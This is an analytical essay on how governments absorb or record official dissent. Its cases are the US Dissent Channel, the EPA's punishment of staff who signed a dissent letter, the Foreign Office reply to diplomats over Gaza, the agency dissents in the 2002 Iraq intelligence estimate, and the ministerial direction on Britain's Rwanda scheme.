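The channel did not keep any of these people from resigning. Any diplomats it did dissuade would have opposed the war, filed a message and stayed, and the public does not know how many did so. The department can keep messages about the invasion secret until 2028 under the 25-year limit on withholding such records.

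According to Foreign Policy In Focus's account of Gurman's book, the channel even led some diplomats to object in public. Diplomats had once tailored their dissents to powerful readers inside the government, but the channel buried such memoranda, so by the 2000s some diplomats were writing for the public instead. If that is right, a channel that buries dissent too reliably stops keeping it private, because everyone learns that the channel is useless. But the channel had existed for 30 years by then, and an unpopular war explains the public letters just as well.

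In *The Duty of Diplomatic Dissent*, Kiesling later called the effect of dissent on policy unimpressive, whether it came through official channels or public resignations. He still wanted the State Department to revive the Dissent Channel, because it was meant to protect people with unwelcome knowledge. But he thought a dissenter could prevent a blunder only by bringing in domestic politics and making the mistake more politically damaging.

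Public objections generally had more effect when members of Congress were willing and able to act on them. Richardson's resignation mattered because Congress and much of the public were ready to act on it. Harris was in a stronger position once he had a congressman's support. Congress had authorised the Iraq war the previous October, so by February the officials who resigned over it had no vote left to influence.

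Career officials who organise political pressure against a president may be doing a job that belongs to politicians. Dean Acheson, who left Franklin Roosevelt's administration in 1933 over economic policy, kept quiet for roughly this reason. Shapiro admired him for it because voters had chosen Roosevelt to decide. An official who follows Kiesling's advice also needs to be fairly sure of being right, and Kenney later doubted the scale of the killings in Bosnia.

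### The declaration at the Environmental Protection Agency

On 30 June 2025, staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency published a "Declaration of Dissent" addressed to its head, Lee Zeldin. They accused him of abandoning protections for public health and politicising science, and criticised cuts to research. They signed as private citizens. Counts of signers range from more than 170 to more than 600, perhaps because some sources include former staff, anonymous signers or people who added their names later.

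Zeldin responded quickly. On 3 July the EPA told about 140 signers of the declaration that it was investigating them and put them on leave. At the end of August it began firing people. According to Newsday, the agency said that supervisors had made individual decisions after a thorough investigation, and that the declaration contained inaccurate information meant to mislead the public. In early September the agency suspended about 100 more signers for two weeks without pay, according to a staff union count reported in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025).

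The EPA fired about 15 people over a dissent letter, according to Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025). A letter from 22 senators, published by Senator Murray's office (2026), puts the number at 20. The agency reportedly chose these employees because they had public-facing roles. Seven were still on probation, when federal employees have few protections.

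The agency's own staff had advised against much of this. Bogardus (2026), in *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’*, reported from internal emails that the agency's ethics officials had found the signers were within their rights. According to the senators' letter, one of the agency's personnel lawyers also warned managers that the discipline would violate the First Amendment. These were internal objections too, made through ordinary channels by people whose job was to give such advice, but Zeldin's managers went ahead anyway.

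Staff at other agencies who signed similar letters were treated far less harshly. At the National Institutes of Health, most signers faced no action, and one returned after about six months on paid leave. FEMA, the emergency management agency, put more than a dozen signers on paid leave for eight months and then reinstated them. NASA and the National Science Foundation punished no one. These details come from PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026). PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, is helping six of the EPA staff challenge their removal. NASA has had a formal dissent procedure since it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, but some of its staff still signed a public letter.

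The cases of the EPA employees disciplined over the dissent letter were apparently still undecided in late 2026. Six of those who lost their jobs had appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes. In April 2026, dozens of suspended staff got free lawyers for their own appeals (Government Executive, *EPA workers disciplined for dissent letter get legal aid from whistleblower groups*, 2026). In July, seven former employees sued for their jobs back, saying the agency had picked them because they had fewer protections, not because they had done anything wrong (Wagner, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*, 2026). In September, the union sued the agency for cancelling its contract, arguing that the cancellation was partly meant to make the signers easier to discipline (Wagner, *EPA union sues management over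 contract termination*, 2026).

There is no public sign that Zeldin changed any of the policies the signers attacked. The punishments made the declaration more famous, but they also shifted attention from those policies to the employees' right to speak. The senators' letter, sent exactly a year after the declaration, spends three short lines on drinking water, chemical reporting and research cuts, and nearly all the rest on that right. Kiesling wanted dissenters to make bad policies more politically damaging. In this case Zeldin, more than the signers, made it more politically damaging to punish dissenters.

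Comparing agencies is a rough way to test whether fear of punishment pushes people out of public protest and into official procedures. If it does, EPA staff should now use internal channels more, and sign fewer open letters, than staff at the National Institutes of Health. EPA staff may also avoid both. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

### The Gaza letter at the British Foreign Office

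On 16 May 2025, 310 British diplomats wrote privately to the foreign secretary, David Lammy, about their government's policy on Gaza. They told him that Britain might be complicit in Israeli violations of international law and objected to continuing arms sales. They also reminded him of a July 2024 letter in which 170 staff had made five recommendations. One was to use every available means to stop further violations. Another, according to Civil Service World's *Civil servants ‘can resign’ if they strongly oppose Gaza policy*, was to create a better way for staff to challenge policy. The journalist Rivkah Brown (2025) published the new letter and the reply in *Foreign Office Bosses Have a Suggestion for Staff With Gaza Conscience*, and reported that no one had answered the 2024 letter or carried out any of its recommendations.

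The department already had several outlets for disagreement. Soon after the war began, it held three "challenge boards", at which 15 to 20 staff with relevant expertise criticised a policy while someone recorded their points without names. It also held about five listening sessions on Gaza with senior officials, and the organisers reportedly banned note-taking at one of them. An official told Rivkah Brown that the boards had no clear outcome.

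Oliver Robbins and Nick Dyer, the two most senior civil servants at the Foreign Office (FCDO), replied on 29 May, rather than Lammy. The FCDO's *Letter to the Foreign Secretary on Gaza* did not discuss arms sales or any of the recommendations. It said unhappy staff could, for example, advise through their managers, ask for different work, talk to a confidential staff counsellor, or appeal to the Civil Service Commission if they thought an instruction broke the civil service code. Those with a profound disagreement could resign, which the letter called "an honourable course".

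Two officials with no power over the policy responded to a complaint about it by explaining how to raise complaints, which is strong evidence of absorption. In the BBC's *Foreign Office staff told to consider resigning if they disagree over Gaza*, a former official said the reply gave the government "plausible deniability", which amounts to saying that it served as cover.

Robbins defended himself before MPs in July. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Work of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2025), he denied telling people to leave or censoring debate. He is right about the text, which puts resignation last and reserves it for extreme cases. He said that a third or more of the questions he and Dyer answered at a recent all-staff meeting had been about Gaza and related issues, and that in 23 years he had not seen any department offer its staff so many ways to raise concerns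 about a single issue. His principle that civil servants advise freely and then carry out what ministers lawfully decide is also respectable. But the signers had complained that the policy might not be lawful. Robbins answered that the department had taken legal advice and that the High Court had recently tested the ministers' decisions.

The listening sessions worked poorly, if at all, as safety valves. Coser's theory predicts that people calm down after venting, but Foreign Office staff kept protesting. Their May letter was at least the fourth of its kind since late 2023, and it had almost twice as many signatures as the one from the previous July.

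Mark Smith, who had helped assess whether arms sales were legal, resigned in August 2024. He told the BBC that he had objected through every official procedure and that his superiors had ignored him. As of June 2025, he was the only civil servant known to have resigned so publicly over Gaza, though several others had left more quietly for similar reasons.

A few weeks after Smith left, Lammy suspended about 30 of some 350 licences for arms exports to Israel, but the government had begun reviewing the licences soon after it took office in July. Three days after the May 2025 letter, Britain, France and Canada threatened Israel with "concrete actions" in a joint statement. Governments can rarely agree on a joint statement that fast, so work on it probably began before the letter. The letters may have helped people who were already arguing for these steps, but nobody has shown that they did.

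In a further setback for the signers, budget cuts had led the Foreign Office by October 2026 to close a unit that monitored alleged war crimes in Gaza (Shehadi, 2026, *UK loses 'leverage' to prevent atrocities in global wars*). It is not publicly known what happened to the 310 signers.

### When the critics go

Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that the departure of vocal critics can relieve pressure on the people in charge. *The Great Wall of Silence* (Brito Vieira, 2020) reworks his account of voice and exit for authoritarian regimes, with China as the main example. Hirschman's point applies less well in a democracy, because a British or American official who leaves can usually talk to a newspaper.

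Resignations can still reduce opposition inside a department. Suppose five people in an office of 20 oppose a policy. Three resign, and the department replaces them with people who have no strong view. The share of opponents falls from a quarter to a tenth although nobody has changed their mind, and the minister hears fewer objections at the next meeting. Something like this may have happened on Bosnia. Kenney had already resigned when Clinton ordered the review, which left more of the work to people who had designed the policy. The result might have been the same if he had stayed, because Harris, Western and Rubin were still in the department.

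Whether a departure relieves pressure on the government depends mostly on what the person does next. Smith and Harris kept causing trouble from outside, but those who left quietly, more than nine in ten in the American figures, did not. In a later essay quoted by The Intercept, Hirschman thought that people with "nowhere to exit to" use their voice with special energy. If he was right, reminding critics that they are free to leave might reduce the pressure even if few of them go.

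The Foreign Office was also paying staff to leave. Robbins told MPs in the same hearing that about 500 people would go through a voluntary scheme that year, and that he expected to cut 15 to 25 per cent of staff by 2029. A disillusioned signer could have taken the payment and left without mentioning Gaza, and the department would have recorded the departure as a budget saving. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but it would be very hard to find out.

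That difficulty affects the whole argument about deflection, because almost all the evidence comes from people who did something visible, such as resigning, signing or filing. The argument depends most on officials who would have resigned or spoken out if they had not had a channel, but they are largely unobserved, as are those who disagreed and did nothing. Rubin objected to the Bosnia policy and stayed, but without his own testimony nobody can say whether he would have quit without a dissent channel.

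Recent resignations could provide a better test than the old ones. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog group CREW, counts 72 American officials who resigned publicly after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, including people who believed they had been asked to break the law or their oath. That is more than twice the number Weisband and Franck found in 70 years, though they looked only at senior officials. The 72 came from 13 agencies, and a researcher could compare resignation rates at agencies with and without a dissent channel. The comparison would be crude, because the administration asked different things of different agencies, and it would miss everyone who kept quiet.

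## The dissent in the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, a few months before three American diplomats resigned over the invasion of Iraq, two agencies recorded their disagreement in the intelligence estimate, a central document in the case for war. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disputed the claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and the Energy Department disputed the main evidence for it. Both were right on those points. Their objections also had advantages over a Dissent Channel message, because they came from whole agencies and appeared in the same document as the view they criticised, before Congress voted.

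### How an agency dissents

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative written judgment on a national security question. In 2002 it formally belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and chaired a board of the agencies' chiefs. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the procedure. A senior officer circulates a draft, and analysts from each agency meet to debate the wording. An agency that cannot persuade the others may write a dissenting footnote or text box, and the chiefs then approve the whole text. Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates from 1952 to 1967, explained that the chiefs could not outvote the Director but could record their own views in footnotes.

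An estimate usually takes three to six months, but this one took less than three weeks. The request came from the Senate rather than the White House. Senator Richard Durbin, a Democrat, asked for the estimate on 9 September because Congress would soon have to vote on the war, and several colleagues then made the same request. Analysts had one day, 25 September, to argue over the draft together, and the agency chiefs approved it on 1 October. There was no time to send it to the usual outside reviewers. An official who helped run the process told the committee that the reviewers would only have been "an amen chorus", but two agencies had disagreed with the nuclear section.

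### What the two agencies disputed

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind needed for a bomb. The government's best nuclear experts worked at the Energy Department. One day after the CIA's first paper, they wrote that the tubes more likely had some other use, and within a month they had found one.

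The tubes were 81 millimetres wide, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. Iraq had told United Nations inspectors in 1996 that it made rockets from tubes of the same size and alloy, and the inspectors had found more than 66,000 such tubes at one factory. The tubes were only about half as wide as those in Iraq's earlier centrifuge prototype, and their walls were over three times too thick for a centrifuge. The Energy Department called their use in a centrifuge "credible but unlikely".

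The CIA kept to its view and told readers that the tubes matched a 1950s centrifuge design, a claim the committee found to be false. In September 2002 the CIA gave its papers to outside contractors, who reported a day later that the tubes suited centrifuges, without having discussed the data with any other agency. George Tenet, the Director, testified that he first heard of the dispute that month, almost a year and a half after it began.

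INR accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and dissented more broadly. In the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), it agreed that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. But it did not see a compelling case that Iraq had an "integrated and comprehensive approach" to getting them, and it refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. It also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The most specific report described a deal to buy up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of uranium, from Niger.

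The two dissents agreed only in part. The Energy Department still thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and in July 2002 it had listed the Niger report among its reasons. A reader who trusted the Energy Department on the tubes and INR on the uranium would have been left with little evidence beyond some dual-use equipment, activity at a few suspect sites and Saddam's meetings with scientists. But a reader who only counted agencies would have seen that INR alone did not accept that the programme had restarted.

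The estimate's count of agencies was also misleading. It attributed the centrifuge theory to "most agencies", but the four that analysed every kind of intelligence had split evenly, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency for the theory and the Energy Department and INR against it. The theory had a majority only because the estimate also counted two agencies that mainly collected intercepts and satellite images.

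### What survived in the shorter versions

Officials gave the dispute over the tubes less space as they condensed the estimate for different readers. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) quotes the one-page summary prepared for President George W. Bush. The public got a white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), on 4 October.

| Document | What it told readers about the dispute over the tubes |
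|---|---|
| Full estimate, about 90 pages | Long arguments from both agencies, in an annex |
| Key judgments, at the front | One sentence on the Energy Department's view and a paragraph from INR |
| President's summary, as quoted by Waas | One line naming both agencies |
| Public white paper | "Some believe" the tubes were for conventional weapons; no agency named |
| CIA paper sent to Bush in December 2002 | Nothing |

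INR's doubts about the uranium were hard to find even in the full text. INR disagreed with so much of the nuclear section that it wrote its dissent in text boxes instead of objecting to each point. When staff moved the discussion of the tubes to an annex, they accidentally moved INR's sentence on uranium with it. The sentence ended up on page 84, about 60 pages after the claim it disputed, and INR's analysts did not notice the change in the draft. Anyone who read only the passage on uranium saw the claim that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to get it and no sign of disagreement.

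The accident made things worse, but the text boxes already had the drawback of letting the majority keep its wording. One Energy Department analyst told the committee that the estimate "turned out fair in the end", because it included the department's position on the tubes. This sounds a little like Coser's safety valve, but it is also a reasonable view of an analyst's job, which is to inform the decision and leave it to others. Another department analyst regretted that the rush had prevented "lots of good scientific debate".

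The recorded dissents also understated the disagreement. Air Force intelligence objected to the claim that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological weapons. An INR analyst agreed with the Air Force but did not join its footnote, which the analyst blamed on the speed of the process.

Reporters disagree about the president's summary. *Bush and CIA Won't Release Paper* (Jehl, 2004) reported that it contained none of the dissents, citing congressional officials who described Senate staff notes. Waas seems more likely to be right about the tubes, because he quotes the line itself. He quotes nothing on INR's wider doubts or the uranium, so Jehl's sources may have been right about those. The White House received 80 copies of the summary but refused to give one to the committee.

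The white paper dropped INR's alternative view and the Air Force's objection. It also stated many judgments as facts by removing phrases such as "we judge". The officer in charge told the committee that this was a matter of style, because a paper without a named author had no "we". Officials said they left out the agencies' names so that Iraq would not learn which cover story American experts found believable.

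That is a sensible precaution in general, but it made little sense for the tubes. Iraq had told the inspectors six years earlier that they were for rockets, and The New York Times had reported the agencies' dispute on 13 September. Without the names, the public could not tell that the "some" experts included the government's leading nuclear specialists, which made the dissent sound much less important.

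In December the CIA wrote a paper on Iraq's latest weapons declaration and labelled it a "U.S. analysis". In it, the CIA complained that Iraq had failed to explain the tubes or the Niger uranium. The paper reached Bush before INR or the Energy Department could comment on the draft. INR protested, but talking points written a week later again left out the dissents. An Energy Department analyst warned in an email that the administration would "ultimately look foolish" over the tubes and Niger.

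### How many members of Congress read it

Members of Congress could read the full classified estimate before they voted. The Hill later surveyed senators for *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. In that survey, 22 senators said they had read the estimate, and the offices of 38 others said they had not. Congressional aides who guarded the copies put the number much lower, at no more than six senators and a handful of House members. The true number may be closer to the aides' figure, since by the time of the survey it was embarrassing to admit not having read the estimate.

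Senators could learn of the main dispute without reading all 90 pages, because the key judgments, which took up about five pages, included both INR's view and the Energy Department's doubts about the tubes. Staff had left the uranium claim out of that section, so a senator who read only those pages would have missed both the claim and the objection to it.

At least two senators took the dissents seriously. Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, cited them when he voted against the war, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. Durbin pointed to the split over the tubes as one sign that Iraq was not an imminent threat. His amendment to authorise force only against such a threat lost by 70 votes to 30. The Senate then approved the war by 77 to 23.

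### Why the dissents changed so little

One explanation is that readers never saw the dissents. This fits the public best, because people who relied on the white paper could learn that some experts doubted the centrifuge theory, but not who those experts were or what INR's broader argument was. It fits Congress less well, since any member who wanted to read the key judgments could do so.

In July 2003 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said that if there were doubts about the intelligence behind the estimate, nobody had passed them on to her, Bush or Vice President Dick Cheney. But officials told Waas that Tenet gave Bush the summary and that Bush read it in front of him. Less than a week later, in a speech in Cincinnati, Bush cited the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme without mentioning the disagreement. Rice's staff had heard about the Energy Department's doubts almost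 a year before the estimate, according to the New York Times.

A second possibility is that readers saw the dissents and had some reason to give them little weight. INR conceded that Iraq might be running a full nuclear programme, and a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 many officials would have thought that risk was bad enough. But Durbin, in comments attached to the committee's report, wrote that policymakers asked few questions about the weapons dissents and many more when analysts found only weak links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. He inferred that they questioned the analysis that did not support a war. His evidence is suggestive, but he opposed the war, and he himself complained that the committee had not interviewed senior policymakers.

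The third explanation, that the decision did not depend on the estimate, has the most support as an account of the White House. The administration had not asked for the estimate. In May, a White House committee had asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons, and work on it began four months before work on the classified estimate. On 26 August, Cheney told a veterans' convention that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An analyst told the committee that "the going-in assumption was we were going to war" and that some deployments had already begun. The historian John Prados also put the campaign for war before the intelligence in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*.

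This doesn't prove that Bush could not have changed his mind, since governments prepare for wars they may not fight and the analyst was describing an impression. But even if INR and the Energy Department had won their argument completely, much of the case for war would have remained, because neither disputed the estimate's claim, which was also wrong, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They disputed only the nuclear claim, which was the most frightening part of the case because, as Rice had warned on television, the first firm proof might be "a mushroom cloud".

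The dissents were probably close to a ritual objection for Bush, but not for Congress, where Graham and Durbin used them. They still had little chance of changing the result of the vote, because 27 supporters of the war would have had to switch sides just to produce a tie.

Objections could still affect what officials said. Secretary of State Colin Powell acknowledged the disagreement over the tubes when he presented the case for war to the United Nations in February 2003. Rice explained that Powell's own intelligence bureau held the dissenting view.

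A more direct objection kept the uranium claim out of one speech. In early October 2002 the CIA asked the White House to cut the claim from Bush's Cincinnati speech. The next draft kept a vaguer version, so Tenet telephoned Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, and the White House removed it. That call did more than INR's sentence on page 84 by the test of decision-relevance, although the CIA had accepted the claim in the estimate. But the claim returned in Bush's State of the Union address in January.

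### Blame and new rules

Defenders of recorded dissent can reply that the text boxes were useful after the invasion. American inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been dormant for more than a decade. In July 2003 the White House declassified parts of the estimate, including INR's dissent, and in June 2004 the CIA released a censored version of the whole estimate, according to the National Security Archive (2004). A month later the committee agreed unanimously that the evidence had not supported the nuclear claim and that the tubes were for rockets. The committee could show which agencies had been wrong and that others had disagreed with them at the time.

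But recording the dissents also gave some protection to the people who had been wrong. In a statement defending the estimate, the CIA (2003) set out both dissents and stressed that the agencies had agreed on the text before publication. A senior intelligence official told Jehl, "We expect people to read beyond one page." By this argument, readers who missed the dissents were solely at fault for missing them.

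Most of the blame in 2004 fell on the intelligence agencies, because the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had postponed its study of what politicians had told the public. The committee released that study, *Report on Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008), in Bush's last year in office. According to the Senate Democratic Caucus's summary, the administration's statements about a nuclear programme did not convey the "substantial disagreements" among the agencies. The dissents therefore helped establish responsibility, but more than five years after the invasion.

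In her comments on the 2004 report, Senator Barbara Mikulski proposed that people with no stake in the outcome should formally challenge important analysis, perhaps as devil's advocates. Hirschman's warning about predictable objectors such as George Ball would apply to such challengers. In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created a Director of National Intelligence above the CIA and required the director to make sure that differences in analytic judgment reach policymakers.

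Such a rule addresses a real fault, because in 2002 the agencies recorded their disagreements properly and then lost them in shorter documents. Its effect on decisions is much harder to establish, since later estimates and their one-page summaries mostly remain secret. As those papers become public, researchers could test part of it by checking whether each summary names the dissenting agencies and puts their objections beside the disputed claims. But no rule about presentation would have helped much with a president who had already made up his mind.

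## The written direction on Britain's Rwanda scheme

In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the most senior civil servant at Britain's Home Office, told the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, that he could not show that her plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda would be worth the money. Patel ordered him in writing to carry it out, and the Home Office published both letters three days later. Unlike the American agencies' doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes, which reached the public without the agencies' names, Rycroft's objection was published in full and under his name while the decision was still news. This makes the case useful for examining whom a recorded objection protects.

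### How a written direction works

The permanent secretary, the civil servant who runs a British government department, is normally also its accounting officer, and in that role answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. Most of the questions come from the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine whether departments spend efficiently but do not judge the merits of policy.

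The 2025 edition of HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook for accounting officers, sets four standards, which also applied in 2022. Spending is regular if it has a legal basis and fits the budget Parliament approved. It is proper if it meets the standards of conduct Parliament expects, and feasible if the department can carry out the plan accurately and on time. To judge value for money, the accounting officer compares the plan with the alternatives, including doing nothing, and allows for the chance that it will fail.

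When a plan falls short of a standard, the accounting officer should first see whether a change would fix it. If not, and the minister still wants to proceed, the official must ask for a written direction and name the standard that the plan does not meet. A minister who signs takes responsibility for the decision, and the official must then carry it out "without further ado", although a direction cannot make an unlawful act lawful. The official sends the letters to the Public Accounts Committee, the Treasury and the head of the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament. Since 2011, departments have had to publish them unless a matter must stay confidential, according to the government's list of *Ministerial Directions*.

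An American diplomat may file a dissent while the policy continues, but a British accounting officer has a duty to object and should not go ahead until the minister signs a written direction. This resembles one possible ending of the herring story, in which the minister raises the quota but has to sign a public statement that he overruled his own scientist.

A minister can have good reasons to sign a direction. In 2015 the transport secretary directed his permanent secretary to require bidders for a rail franchise in northern England to invest in 120 new carriages. The official thought this was poor value, but the minister thought uncomfortable trains did not fit his plans for the region's economy. *One direction*, a comment on the case from the Institute for Government, a think tank, argues that ministers give most directions for entirely legitimate reasons and that the procedure makes it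 clearer who is accountable.

### The letters of 13 April 2022

Under Patel's plan, Britain would fly people who had arrived illegally since the start of 2022 to Rwanda. Rwanda would decide their asylum claims, and those who succeeded would settle there. The government hoped this would stop others from crossing the Channel in small boats.

In *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel (accessible)*, Rycroft (2022) accepted that the plan was regular, proper and feasible. But he wrote that it would be expensive and could save money only if it deterred enough people from coming. He called the evidence for this deterrent effect "highly uncertain" and did not believe enough could be obtained, though he added that the scheme might still work.

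According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the costs of the UK–Rwanda Partnership* (2024), Britain would pay £370 million in fixed instalments whether or not anyone went, and another £120 million once 300 people had arrived. Each person would cost about £182,000 more, which covered a further payment to Rwanda's development fund, five years of support and the flight. Sending the first 300 people would therefore have cost about £545 million, or £1.8 million each, if they all stayed for five years. No plausible saving on those 300 people could have covered that, so the case for the scheme depended heavily on deterrence.

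Patel (2022) replied the same day in *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft (accessible)*. She conceded that the government could not accurately model the scheme's deterrent effect from the start, but called the scheme "our best chance" of deterring people. She thought it would be imprudent to let the lack of modelling delay a policy that she expected to save lives, and she saw a credible case for spending now to save later. The government was spending over £4.7 million a day on hotels for migrants. The £370 million in fixed payments equalled about 11 weeks of those bills, so a large and lasting fall in arrivals could have recovered the money.

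Patel and Rycroft therefore hardly disagreed about the facts. Neither could show that the scheme would work, but Patel was willing to take the risk, and the rules leave that choice to a minister.

Patel had almost certainly made the decision already. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of AAA (Syria) and others)* (2023) records that the British and Rwandan governments concluded their agreement on the day of the letters. The next day, Patel thanked Rwanda's negotiators for "many many months" of work in her Kigali speech, *UK and Rwanda migration and economic development partnership* (2022). The Home Office published the letters on Easter Saturday.

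The written objection was therefore almost a ritual. A finding that the plan was unlawful might have stopped it, because a direction could not have made it lawful, but Rycroft was satisfied that it was lawful. He told Patel that it was "entirely appropriate" for her to proceed and promised his department's best efforts, as George Ball had promised Johnson his support before arguing against him.

Any real argument would have come before the formal letters. Stanley explains in *Ministerial Directions*, a guide to the procedure, that the letters are "for the record" and follow a period of discussion. Stanley adds that officials draft both the request for a direction and the direction itself, so Home Office staff may have written both sides of this exchange. The earlier discussions are not public and may have involved few people. Cowburn (2022) reported in *What is a ‘ministerial direction’*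 that the refugees minister, who worked in Patel's department, seemed to know nothing about the plan when a radio presenter asked him about it 11 days before the announcement.

### What the scheme cost

The first flight, planned for June 2022, never left because the European Court of Human Rights intervened. In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful because Rwanda might send refugees back to countries where they would be in danger. The government responded with a treaty and a law that declared Rwanda safe. Labour won the July 2024 election and dropped the scheme.

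By that June the government had spent £715 million, including £290 million paid to Rwanda, according to the Home Office (2024). Most of the rest paid for staff, lawyers, computer systems, detention places and flight preparations. The total also covers the Illegal Migration Act, a 2023 law on removing people who arrived illegally, so the Rwanda agreement alone cost less. Rycroft (2024) had made the same point about an earlier figure of £700 million in *Sir Matthew Rycroft to Nick Timothy MP*. Four people went to Rwanda, all voluntarily.

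Cancelling the scheme saved more than £220 million in future payments. Rwanda claimed two instalments of £50 million each, but in June 2026 a panel in The Hague announced that it had rejected the claim, the Associated Press reported (Corder, 2026, *International arbitrators reject $134M claim by Rwanda against UK for scrapped deal*). The arbitrators disagreed about one of the two payments, according to DW. The lawyer David Allen Green thought Britain had been lucky, because the outcome depended on an untidy exchange of diplomatic notes (*The end of the failed Rwanda asylum scheme*).

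Events proved Rycroft only partly right. He had doubted that flights would deter people, but nobody could test that because there were no flights. Small-boat crossings fell by a third in 2023. Rycroft told MPs that he could not credit the Rwanda policy with the fall, part of which came from a drop in the number of Albanians crossing.

The scheme ran into trouble over law and practicality, grounds on which he had not objected, and it was asylum seekers and their lawyers who stopped the flights. His judgment was still defensible, since the first judges to hear the case also thought the policy lawful in principle, and the National Audit Office reports that he saw significant risks under every standard.

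### What the objection changed

Rycroft's letter did not change the decision or delay it. Britain paid Rwanda £140 million that same month.

Officials' doubts may have improved the terms before anyone wrote a letter. Patel mentioned safeguards for taxpayers' money, and the National Audit Office describes several. After an advance of £20 million, Britain would pay for each person's support only in arrears, and either government could end the agreement with three months' notice. The notice clause would limit the loss if the scheme failed, but any competent negotiator would have asked for it, and no account links it to Rycroft's concerns. It was also a poor safeguard against the risk he described, because Rwanda could keep everything it had already received if Britain pulled out.

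The direction contributed to later scrutiny, but slowly. The rules required Rycroft to send the papers to the auditors in 2022, but their investigation began only after the chairs of two Commons committees asked for one on 8 December 2023. The chairs complained that Parliament could not find out what the scheme was costing. Rycroft had told them the evening before about a £100 million payment made that April, and only because the figure had appeared in a footnote to an International Monetary Fund paper. The auditors then set out what Britain had paid and still owed. They gave no verdict on value for money because that depended on whether the scheme deterred anyone, much the same uncertainty Rycroft had faced two years earlier.

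MPs used the direction more directly. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Tim Loughton, a Conservative, asked Rycroft whether he would still need a direction, given everything that had happened since. Rycroft said he would, and that only credible evidence of a deterrent effect could change his mind. Loughton suggested one flight should be enough. Rycroft disagreed, but accepted that a fall in crossings after a flight might count, depending on how much of it his analysts could attribute to the Rwanda scheme.

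Twenty months after the decision, the official responsible for a flagship policy told MPs in public that he had no evidence that it worked. The Dissent Channel's secrecy rules would not let an American diplomat do that. But the government continued the scheme, and in April 2024, after the hearing and the auditors' report, it paid Rwanda another £50 million.

### Cover for the official and cover for the minister

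In *What the Home Secretary's Ministerial Direction on Rwanda signifies*, Green (2022) thought the direction meant that Rycroft wanted Patel to "own the decision", and warned readers not to take it as proof that the plan was bad or unlawful. Peter Riddell, when he ran the Institute for Government, had given Civil Service World a similar explanation of the purpose of directions, saying that the permanent secretary wants protection in front of a select committee.

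Rycroft got that protection. At the hearing in December 2023, no MP blamed him for the decision to spend the money, though they were angry with him for hiding the figures. Meg Hillier, who chaired the session, read him the passage in the Treasury's rules that requires openness and asked whether he thought he had followed it. He said he had, and that the figures were commercially sensitive because Britain might want to negotiate similar agreements with other countries.

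He was less clear about who had decided what. When Hillier asked why the department had refused her committee a private briefing that summer, he said the Home Secretary had made that decision. She replied, "Ministers are deciding, not you". He then said that he was the decision-maker on something like that. The direction covered the choice to go ahead without evidence of value, but not secrecy about the price. An official who had objected to the scheme because of its cost was in a poor position to withhold that cost from the MPs he answered to.

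Patel also got some protection from criticism. Rycroft had certified that the plan met three of the four standards and had told her in writing that going ahead was appropriate. He reminded the MPs of that statement when Loughton compared the scheme's cost with the price of hotels. But publication also gave her critics an authoritative quotation. Within days of the announcement, BBC News' *Rwanda asylum critics have no solutions, says Patel* set his doubts about deterrence beside her claim that the plan would deter people. Four years later Green was still citing those doubts against the scheme.

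The letter probably helped Rycroft more than Patel, because everyone could read his objection and she had to answer it. She also had to reply herself, unlike the foreign secretary who left officials to reply to his staff's letter on Gaza. The dispute over Thomas Boyatt's memorandum on Cyprus had helped Kissinger more than Boyatt, because Kissinger could praise the Dissent Channel while keeping the text from Congress.

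But Patel left the Home Office in September 2022, and her direction was still in place in February 2024. The government paid Rwanda £150 million, more than half of the total, after she left. Rycroft told MPs that he had kept his judgment under review. Under the 2025 rules, accounting officers should check with the minister that a direction still has support when circumstances change significantly. The rules do not require a new minister to sign a new direction, though this would make it harder for a direction to outlast the only politician who had accepted responsibility for it.

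### How often ministers sign and how often they retreat

Some critics see directions as routine insurance for officials. Prospect's *No minister*, published during the pandemic, counted 89 directions since 1990, usually two or three a year and nearly all about value for money. One of the first concerned the Pergau Dam. The annual number rose from five in 2019 to 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021).

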